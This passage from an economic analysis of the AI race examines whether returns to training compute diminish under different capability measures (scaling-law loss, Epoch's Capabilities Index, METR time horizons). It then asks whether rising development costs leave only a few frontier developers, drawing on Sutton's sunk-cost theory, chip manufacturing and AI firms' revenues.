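The answer depends on how capability is measured. The oldest measure is prediction error, and a tenfold increase in training compute removes less than a third of the error that compute can remove. Capability has recently grown faster than compute when measured by the length of task a system can complete, which is a newer measure.

### Prediction error

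A language model learns by predicting the next token, or piece of text. Its loss measures prediction error and rises when the model gives the correct token a low probability. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to compute, the amount of training text and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers should instead expand the model and its training text at about the same rate. In their formula, one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.34, and another to the amount of text raised to the power 0.28. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times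 text, so ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as much of each. That increase reduces the first part of the loss to about 68 percent of its previous value and the second to about 72 percent.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of this law that needs only compute, C:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 · C^(−0.155)

The 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible error, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it to 70 percent of its previous value (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70). For example, it falls from 0.143 at 10^25 FLOP to 0.100 at 10^26, which lowers the total loss by only about 2 percent.

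Later work revised the exponents but still found diminishing returns. With the exponent of 0.057 that Gundlach and colleagues take from Kaplan's paper, ten times the compute would leave 88 percent of the reducible error. Pearce and Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results to the small models in Kaplan's experiments and to parameters that Kaplan's team didn't count. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's formula in 2024. Their results imply a compute exponent of about 0.18, so ten times the compute would leave 66 percent of the reducible error.

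Even with the exponent settled, the same law can produce three different cost curves:

- If the index is the loss itself, cutting the reducible error from 0.3 to 0.2 takes about 14 times the compute, and cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 88 times. No budget can remove the last 0.1, so the curve is steeper than exponential.
- If each halving of the reducible error counts as one step, every step takes 88 times the compute, and the curve is exactly exponential.
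- If capability is one divided by the reducible error, compute rises with capability to the power 6.5, which is steep but not exponential.

The choice of measure also affects whether a follower appears to catch up. Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a developer that always spends $1,000, while both benefit from better chips and methods. Under their formula, the gap in loss peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks towards zero, so they argue that cheap models will end up close to the best ones. But the ratio between the two developers' reducible errors keeps growing by 22 percent a year. They acknowledge that the difference in loss may be a poor guide to relative performance in competitive settings, which are what race models describe.

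### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. According to Globaia, which charts the index, it estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models that took several benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

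Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics in more detail. In that index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is a logistic function of its ability minus the question's difficulty, so equal increases in ability multiply the odds of a correct answer to a given question by the same factor. Such an index has no ceiling as long as its makers keep adding harder questions.

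In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Since then, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 20 points for reasoning models and about 9 for non-reasoning models.

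If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the compute needed rises exponentially with the score. Ten more points would take about 3 times the compute at the recent rate and 13 times at the older one. So returns on this index diminish in both periods, but less severely in the recent one.

The estimated change in the rate depends on where the analyst divides the data. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, estimates that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, which corresponds to a rise from 11 to 21 points per tenfold increase in compute. If that date is right, the acceleration began five months before the first reasoning models came out, so those models can't fully explain it.

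The index also allows a cleaner test, because it scores small and large models that one developer trained at about the same time. Meta trained the released sizes of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the compute used to train each model is proportional to its size. It did roughly the same with Llama 3.1.

| Models compared | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI points | Points per tenfold increase |
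|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |

All three figures are below 20, and in the Llama 3.1 family the return falls as the models get larger. That would make the cost curve steeper than exponential on this index. However, the 90 percent intervals around the individual scores are 6 to 17 points wide, so the last row could easily be noise. The models are also older ones without reasoning training.

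### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

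Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth a year. If compute grows fivefold over the same year, the elasticity is

log(10) / log(5) ≈ 1.4

Doubling compute would then go with a time horizon 2.7 times as long. On this index, returns to compute appear to increase.

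According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, METR's time horizon grew only about threefold a year before 2024. With the same growth in compute, that gives an elasticity of about 0.7, so returns to compute were diminishing in that period.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would keep the elasticity between about 1.3 and 1.6. A systematic error in the human times, however, could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The analysis could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

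Estimates for the best models are also imprecise when those models fail few of a test's tasks. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's older set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks.

Equal multiples of human time also may not be equal steps for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time across the flat range doesn't mean steady progress. Outside that range, difficulty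 rises almost in line with the logarithm, so the problem matters less for recent models.

The ECI and the time horizon show different trends mostly because of their units. In a year, the frontier gains 14 ECI points and its time horizon grows about tenfold, so a doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly 4 points. Because the ECI behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, the same progress can look like diminishing returns on the ECI and increasing returns on the time horizon.

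### Separating compute from other causes

None of these trends over time isolates the effect of training compute. For example, GPT-5 scores 12 ECI points above GPT-4.5 even though its final training run used less compute, so the gain came from other changes.

Several of those changes arrived together. Epoch AI's study of acceleration lists three: developers used more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task; they let models use more compute when answering; and models began to write out their reasoning. The study fitted eight kinds of curve to four capability measures and checked how well each predicted later models' results. Three of the measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon, had accelerated. The best fit for these three was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models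 started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

Progress on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, had not accelerated. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This difference suggests that much of the higher return on the ECI and the time horizon comes from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

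Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. Pre-training is the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate uses a curve fitted to test scores and pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, reasoning training gave OpenAI's o1 the equivalent of about 9 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. At fivefold growth a year, developers would need about 16 months to increase compute that much.

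The calculation can include all kinds of algorithmic progress in the same way. If better methods multiply the effect of compute, a threefold improvement in methods and a fivefold increase in compute together act like 15 times the compute. The table assumes this and divides the recent trends by the combined growth.

| Assumed algorithmic progress per year | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | Elasticity of time horizon |
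|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1.4 |
| 2× | 14 | 1.0 |
| 3× | 12 | 0.85 |
| 6× | 9.5 | 0.68 |
| 44× | 6 | 0.43 |

The figures from twofold to sixfold cover Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, and threefold is its central estimate. The last row uses one of the estimates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which measures how fast compute requirements fall for a capability that has already been achieved. Even at threefold, the apparent increasing returns on the time horizon become diminishing returns. The ECI column also moves into the range of the Llama comparisons, which held methods nearly constant.

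The table still counts gains from run-time compute as gains from training compute. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the ECI are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 3 points above GPT-5.5, more than a fifth of a normal year's progress. Gundlach and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that run-time compute can replace training compute, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. Run-time compute would then have the same diminishing returns as training compute. They are less sure that it would if run-time compute lets models learn new kinds of skill.

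Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, likewise find that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, though larger initial training runs still help. By 2026, AI systems were also speeding up the research, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks they made it about twice as fast.

The gains from reinforcement learning may slow. As long as it uses only a small share of a developer's compute, the developer can expand it much faster than total compute. Raising its share from 1 to 50 percent gives it 50 times as much compute with no increase in the total, but after that its share can at most double. For similar reasons, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, METR still estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year.

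### The case for a scaling wall

Two papers from late 2025 argue that returns to scale have become very small. Each relies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to MMLU-Pro accuracy as a function of training compute. Accuracy on the curve levels off near 95 percent. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI.

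El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares yearly gains on MMLU with annual spending on research and development. The gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. The gain per billion dollars therefore fell to about one-twentieth of its earlier level.

These calculations describe diminishing returns on the two tests, but scores on any test with a maximum must flatten as models approach it, even if the models keep improving at the same rate. Suppose the gain of 16.1 points in 2021 started from 44 percent and the gain of 3.6 points in 2025 started from 88 percent. The earlier gain would have removed 29 percent of the remaining errors, and the later one 30 percent.

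Researchers also partly choose where to put the ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to MMLU with a ceiling of 80 percent because no model in their data had scored higher. Shukla's curve reaches 90 percent on the harder test at a level of compute that a model had already used. Shukla anchors the curve to only two models and uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, although in Hoffmann's formula that number applies to parameters. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute would leave 46 percent of the reducible error, rather than 70 percent.

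Progress on broader measures continued after the two papers came out. The record on the ECI rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a little faster than the 14-point trend. Capability in general had therefore not stalled at that time, but the returns to pre-training compute alone could still have been small, because the newer models also benefited from the other changes.

An index without a ceiling isn't necessarily better. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks show which model is better but not by how much. A small gain in score could be a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where the statistical model sets the size of each interval, and makes a similar objection to loss. If this is right, the claim that returns diminish is neither true nor false of capability in general,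 though it can still be true or false of a stated index.

### From capability to economic value

A race model can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring what capability is worth to the players, since gains in capability can diminish without their monetary value diminishing too. An older example comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of the programs it wrote that worked from about 65 to 75 percent, and a budget of $1 billion would raise it only to about 80 percent. Yet CSET notes that small improvements might "unlock" valuable or dangerous capabilities.

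This can happen with long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of tasks. At 99.5 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent. That gain of half a percentage point per step would be worth a lot to a customer who pays only for finished tasks, but might be worth nothing to one who needs 90 percent of them finished.

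Accumulated small improvements in prediction can't explain the growth in METR's time horizon unless errors on tasks fall much faster than loss. Halving the error per step doubles the length of job that a system can complete in half of its attempts. If that error fell in proportion to the reducible error in the scaling law, ten times the compute would increase that length by only 43 percent, far less than METR's time horizon has grown.

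Value can also grow more slowly than an index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of how long a task models can complete with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure for matching models and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

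The 80 percent threshold may explain part of that gap. If 15 percent of requests at a company are impossible or too vague to complete, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If 20 percent are, it has to succeed at all the others, so the in-house horizon would be very short even for a capable model. But a company that pays for AI cares about messy requests too, so the lower figures may better reflect the model's value to the company.

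METR's results vary with the kind of work. In its November 2026 tests, METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). More compute may therefore help less in winning a prize that depends on judgement than one that depends on code.

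Suppose ten times the compute adds 12 ECI points. If those 12 points raise a developer's revenue tenfold, the elasticity of revenue to compute is 1, and returns in money are constant. The elasticity is about 0.48 if revenue rises threefold and about 1.5 if it rises thirtyfold. All three cases have the same logarithmic returns on the ECI.

### What a modeller should state

The choice of index can change a model's predictions severalfold. The table shows the earlier two-player contest under three elasticities, with linear costs, a decisiveness of 1 and a prize of value V.

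| Index and what is held fixed | Elasticity | Odds from twice the compute | Spending by each of two equal players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One divided by reducible error; methods fixed | 0.155 | 1.11 : 1 | 0.04V |
| Time horizon; assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year | 0.85 | 1.8 : 1 | 0.21V |
| Time horizon; nothing held fixed | 1.44 | 2.7 : 1 | 0.36V |

The ninefold difference in spending appears because decisiveness is held at 1 in every row. A modeller who changes the index has to estimate decisiveness again, because a 10 percent lead in reducible error might matter far more to customers than a 10 percent lead in time horizon.

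What a modeller should hold fixed depends on the question. To compare two rivals at the same date with access to the same methods, a modeller needs the return on training compute with methods and run-time compute held constant. Comparisons between AI models in the same family come closest to measuring this. For a forecast over several years, the modeller should let methods improve but represent that improvement separately. Otherwise, a player that doubles its compute in the model also receives research progress without funding it.

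A usable assumption would specify the index, the size of the return and what stays constant, for example, "With the methods of 2023 and 2024 and no extra run-time compute, ten times the training compute adds 5 to 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index." The return is expressed in points per tenfold increase in compute, rather than as an elasticity, because the index has arbitrary units.

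## Do rising costs leave only a few competitors?

Rising development costs drive firms out of a race only if revenue fails to keep up. But in some industries, firms respond to a larger market by spending more on quality, so costs rise along with revenue and the larger market attracts no new competitors. AI developers at the frontier face this pressure to spend more, while better methods and chips make existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce.

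### Why a larger market may not hold more firms

A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton distinguished two kinds. Technology fixes the size of exogenous sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, while firms choose how much to spend on endogenous ones, such as research or advertising.

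Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out the model step by step, starting with exogenous costs. Each of N identical firms pays ε to enter and then decides how much to sell. Customers spend a total of S whatever the price. More competitors mean a lower price and a smaller share for each firm, so a firm earns S/N² before subtracting its entry cost. Firms keep entering until this profit equals ε, which gives

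N = √(S/ε)

If S is 100 and ε is 4, the market holds five firms. If the market becomes four times as large, it holds ten.

Now suppose that each firm also chooses the quality of its product, u, and that customers buy whatever offers the most quality for its price. A firm's total sunk cost becomes

F(u) = ε + (a/γ) · (u^γ − 1)

where a is the unit cost of research, and returns to research diminish faster when γ is higher. In a larger market, each improvement in quality wins more revenue, so every firm spends more. Since the others do the same, nobody gains market share, but everyone now has a higher cost to recover. In a very large market, the number of firms settles where

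N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The size of the market has dropped out of the equation, so further growth pays for better products and adds no firms.

The number of firms can even fall as S grows. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives an example with γ equal to 2, in which the number of firms rises to about 3.2 when S reaches roughly 1,000, then slowly declines towards 2.6. (The model allows fractions of a firm.) Customers still benefit, because quality triples as S grows from 1,000 to 10,000, while the price rises by about 10 percent.

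### Steeper costs can leave room for more firms

It seems natural that a steeper cost curve would leave fewer firms, but this model implies the opposite.

| γ | Firms in a very large market |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 6.9 |

When improvements are very expensive, a firm has less reason to outspend its rivals, so sunk costs stay lower and the market has room for more firms.

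In a large market, γ is the percentage by which sunk costs rise when quality rises by one percent, so it is the inverse of the elasticity of quality with respect to spending. If customers value an AI model in proportion to one divided by its reducible error, the scaling law discussed earlier gives a γ of about 6.5 and room for five developers. If they value it in proportion to METR's time horizon, with the elasticity of 0.85 that allows for algorithmic progress, γ is about 1.2 and there is room for only two. The choice of capability index can change the predicted number of competitors as well as their spending.

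If sunk costs instead rise exponentially with quality u, each further 1% of quality requires a larger percentage increase in spending than the last. The number of firms then never levels off as the market grows, but it rises extremely slowly. A market worth 1,000 times the basic cost of entry holds 3.8 firms, and a market a thousand times larger than that holds only 6.8. With exogenous costs, the same market growth would increase the number of firms 32-fold.

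The model assumes a single product. In a more general version that Sheldon describes, firms can improve separate product lines. If research on one line doesn't help with the others, and customers don't see the products as substitutes, an industry can have both high research spending and many specialised firms. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that AI developers have some economies of scope, since one company can build models for several uses more cheaply than several companies can. This favours a few general developers, although a small company may survive in a niche where general models are no better.

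### Evidence from other industries

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, compared a wider set of markets and found support for most of its predictions. Markets with exogenous costs had a lower minimum concentration than markets with endogenous costs, and their minimum fell faster as market size grew. The theory predicts only this minimum, so a market can be more concentrated for other reasons.

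The early film industry shows how rising costs can exclude firms that are still profitable. In the 1900s, European companies at times supplied up to 60 percent of the films released in the United States. By 1920, they had almost disappeared from that market. Bakker (2003), in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*, argues that some companies responded to rapid American growth by spending much more on each film, and that eight surviving companies then dominated the international business. European companies released as much film in the United States in 1919 as in 1914, but the market had grown so much that this was now a marginal share. Their share had begun to fall before the First World War, which then made it harder for them to keep up.

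### The test of advanced chip manufacturing

Chip manufacturing is a closer comparison with AI because its costs also come from pursuing a technical frontier. In 2002, Intel opened a $2 billion factory in New Mexico for the 130-nanometre generation of chips, which more than twenty companies made. In August 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process, leaving three companies at the frontier: TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung and Intel. The same three were producing the newest generation at the end of 2025.

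Factory costs rose steeply in the meantime. In 2010, TSMC announced a factory that would cost NT$300 billion and process more than 1.2 million wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, each year. Its 2018 plan was for a more advanced factory that would cost NT$500 billion, or about $17 billion, and process a little over a million wafers a year. The cost per unit of capacity roughly doubled in less than eight years.

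The market also grew over this period, from $141 billion in worldwide chip sales in 2002 to $469 billion in 2018, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. If factory costs were exogenous, the square-root formula would predict a decline from twenty firms to about twelve, because the market grew 3.3-fold and the cost of a factory about 8.5-fold. The actual fall to three fits endogenous costs better, since the remaining firms kept spending more as the market grew. This test is rough because total sales include memory chips and older generations, the factories differ in size, and the formula leaves out the research needed for each new manufacturing process.

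Many companies that stopped manufacturing chips still design them and pay TSMC to make them. Similarly, many companies build products on AI models that they couldn't afford to train. But the comparison is limited, because companies that leave the frontier of chip manufacturing can sell older generations of chips for many years, whereas an AI model loses most of its market share within one year.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, measured this loss on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The decline was fastest in programming, while translation showed no measurable decline.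 Buyers on OpenRouter can switch easily, so models probably lose share more slowly among large companies with long contracts.

### Can AI developers pay for the escalation?

Vipra and Korinek expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve at lower cost than several can. They reasoned that training costs a lot but serving another customer costs very little. But serving customers has turned out to be a substantial cost. Zhang and colleagues use a median gross margin of 73 percent, which means that serving the model costs 27 cents per dollar of revenue. A larger developer still has lower average costs, but its advantage is smaller than it would be if serving were nearly free.

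The market they study is concentrated but not a monopoly. In the last quarter of their main data, which ends in May 2026, three developers each had more than 5 percent of paid revenue. The ten largest models accounted for 88 percent of it in a typical week.

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, covered nearly all of its operating costs with revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue. The net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of the cost of developing AI.

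Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 47 percent, after growing by 144 percent the quarter before. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, still faster than the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs estimated earlier. If quarterly growth fell below 37 percent, training costs would take a rising share of revenue.

Anthropic also has future spending commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter for another year, they would equal less than three years of revenue. Anthropic can afford these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding it.

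OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Because models lose their market share so quickly, a developer must recover the cost of each one early. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a new model repays its development cost only if its annualised revenue about four weeks after launch is 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. This assumes a gross margin of 60 percent and a market growing as fast as the leading developers' revenue. To repay its final training run alone, Grok 4 would have needed annualised revenue of $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. A $20 billion run, like the earlier nine-month example, would need $52 billion to $62 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue from all its models was $68 billion in the third quarter.

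A developer doesn't need to recover all its costs from one model, because it can use the same data, methods and infrastructure for the next. For the same reason, a firm that skips a generation loses more than that generation's sales. The sunk cost is more like a recurring expense than a one-time cost of entry.

In 2026, xAI, a developer with less revenue, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It also planned a major expansion of Colossus 2 for its own use, so it had not left the race. The deal shows that a follower can sometimes recover much of its spending on hardware, which makes that spending less of a sunk cost than research or training. The option to rent out chips also gives a follower a reason to stop competing, since it may earn more by renting them to the leader than by using them.

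### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Spending at the frontier buys only a temporary lead because the cost of reaching each capability falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and algorithms both contributed to the drop.

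*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, combined a similar figure with progress in chips. It projected that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year.

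Newer estimates vary much more. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* estimates 44-fold, but only for capabilities that some developer has already reached. Both can be right if it is easier to reproduce a result cheaply than to reach a new one. In that case, a modeller should use the higher figure for followers and the lower one for the leader.

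### Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth

The comparison by Gundlach and colleagues of a fast-growing leader with a follower on a fixed budget shows what falling costs do to a leader's advantage. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP, and the difference between their losses after t years is

A · ((g_a · g_h)^t · C₀)^(−α) − A · ((g_a · g_h · g_i)^t · C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the compute that the initial budget buys, and A and α come from the scaling law and equal 1,070 and 0.155. The annual growth factors are 2.8 for algorithms (g_a), 1.4 for hardware (g_h) and 3.57 for the leader's investment (g_i). The investment factor is the fivefold annual growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold improvement in hardware.

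| Years | Leader's budget | Leader's reducible error | Follower's reducible error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.565 | 0.688 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.217 | 0.419 | 0.202 | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.110 | 0.295 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.014 | 0.102 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 19 |

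The difference first grows because the leader has more compute, then shrinks as both reducible errors approach zero. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the date of the peak:

t = 1/(α · ln g_i) · ln[ ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a) ]

With the inputs above, this is 3.3 years. Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school, puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the published formula. With the older exponent of 0.057, the formula gives 9.1 years, and Gundlach and colleagues round this to about 10. (The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, also misprints 10^17 operations per dollar as 1,017.)

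Updating the growth factors barely changes the result, which depends far more on the exponent. With factors of 3 for algorithms, 1.49 for hardware and 3.5 for investment, the peak comes after 3.1 years.

The formula doesn't include the starting budget, so for any budget, the time until the leader's advantage peaks is counted from when that budget was enough for a frontier model. Gundlach and colleagues date this to 2017 for a budget of $1,000. GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million in March 2023, so by this calculation the leader's advantage over a developer still spending $40 million would have peaked in 2026.

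### What the evidence on convergence shows

Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in published test scores and found mixed results. They compared the best overall MMLU-Pro score with the best score among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap closed quickly, perhaps partly because the test has a maximum score.

The price comparison also doesn't measure the cost of entering the race, because a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. In their separate calculation for users, a fixed budget per token can run a model nine times larger each year. Since the compute needed to train a model well rises with the square of its size, the user gets the equivalent of about 230 times as much training compute each year. The leader's effective training compute grows only 14-fold a year, so the user soon catches up, but only by running a model that somebody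 else paid to train.

Comparing training budgets would be more relevant to a race, but few companies disclose them, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. They called the results inconclusive, though the gap appeared to be constant or growing. Parameter count is also a poor guide to the total cost of building newer small models, which learn from more text or from larger models' outputs.

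Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or AI-generated text. The paper's scaling law describes learning to predict a fixed body of human text, which limits how much there is to learn. With these other methods, developers can change what a model learns, and it may acquire skills that people don't have. In competitive settings, a player with more compute may also stay ahead by finding situations its opponent doesn't know.

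### Why the leader may keep winning

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets a developer with a given budget reach a higher level. A large investor benefits from the performance effect while smaller ones benefit from the access effect, so the large investor keeps discovering new capabilities first.

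They also agree with part of the case for convergence. If returns diminish quickly, or if a task has a maximum useful performance, the leader gains little from further improvement and others catch up. But leaders have usually increased their investment faster than their competitors, and some keep their best algorithms secret. In a zero-sum contest, such as trading or a court case, even a small advantage can decide who wins.

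With the same technology and budgets, the figures from *Meek Models* can support either outcome, depending on the contest function. If the odds depend on the difference in loss, and the peak difference of 0.202 gives the leader 10-to-1 odds, its odds fall to about 1.5-to-1 by year 15. If the odds instead equal the ratio of the two errors, they rise from 1.9-to-1 when the difference in loss peaks to 19-to-1 in year 15.

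Zhang and colleagues measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. They estimate that, other things being equal, customers use a model about 15 times as much as a rival that is one standard deviation less capable. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year.

This makes it possible to estimate the ratio κ/k from the earlier contest with exponential costs, where κ measures decisiveness and k the steepness of the cost curve. If the frontier's annual advance comes from threefold algorithmic progress and fivefold growth in compute, κ/k is about 1. The ratio falls to 0.8 if algorithmic progress is sixfold and rises to 1.2 if it is twofold. At a value of 1, a developer with twice a rival's compute gets twice the rival's usage, and rivals spend as though returns didn't diminish. The estimate is probably too high, because some of the gains attributed to training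 compute came from extra run-time compute. It also applies only to buyers who can switch easily.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Most come from developers with less compute than the leaders, so these models are a useful measure of how far such developers have caught up.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so followers may need longer to catch up in some fields than on general benchmarks.

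Both lags are much shorter than the two to three years that CNAS projected in 2024 for developers without access to the newest chips, if algorithmic improvements remained widely available. But CNAS assumed fully effective export controls, and Chinese developers have not been completely cut off from advanced chips. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the lag behind the true frontier is longer than three months.

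A developer can still lose many customers by lagging briefly. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' demand estimates with their figure for the rate of progress at the frontier. The price cuts are what a follower would need to match the leader's usage, at the low and high ends of the researchers' range for how strongly buyers respond to price.

| Lag behind the leader | Leader's usage relative to follower's at equal prices | Price cut if buyers respond weakly | Price cut if buyers respond strongly |
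|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 : 1 | 64% | 30% |
| 6 months | 4.1 : 1 | 87% | 51% |
| 12 months | 17 : 1 | 98% | 76% |

A developer three months behind can therefore compete on price, while one a year behind would have to charge very little. A follower whose costs have fallen far enough may be able to afford such discounts, but it then has less money from each sale to fund its next model.

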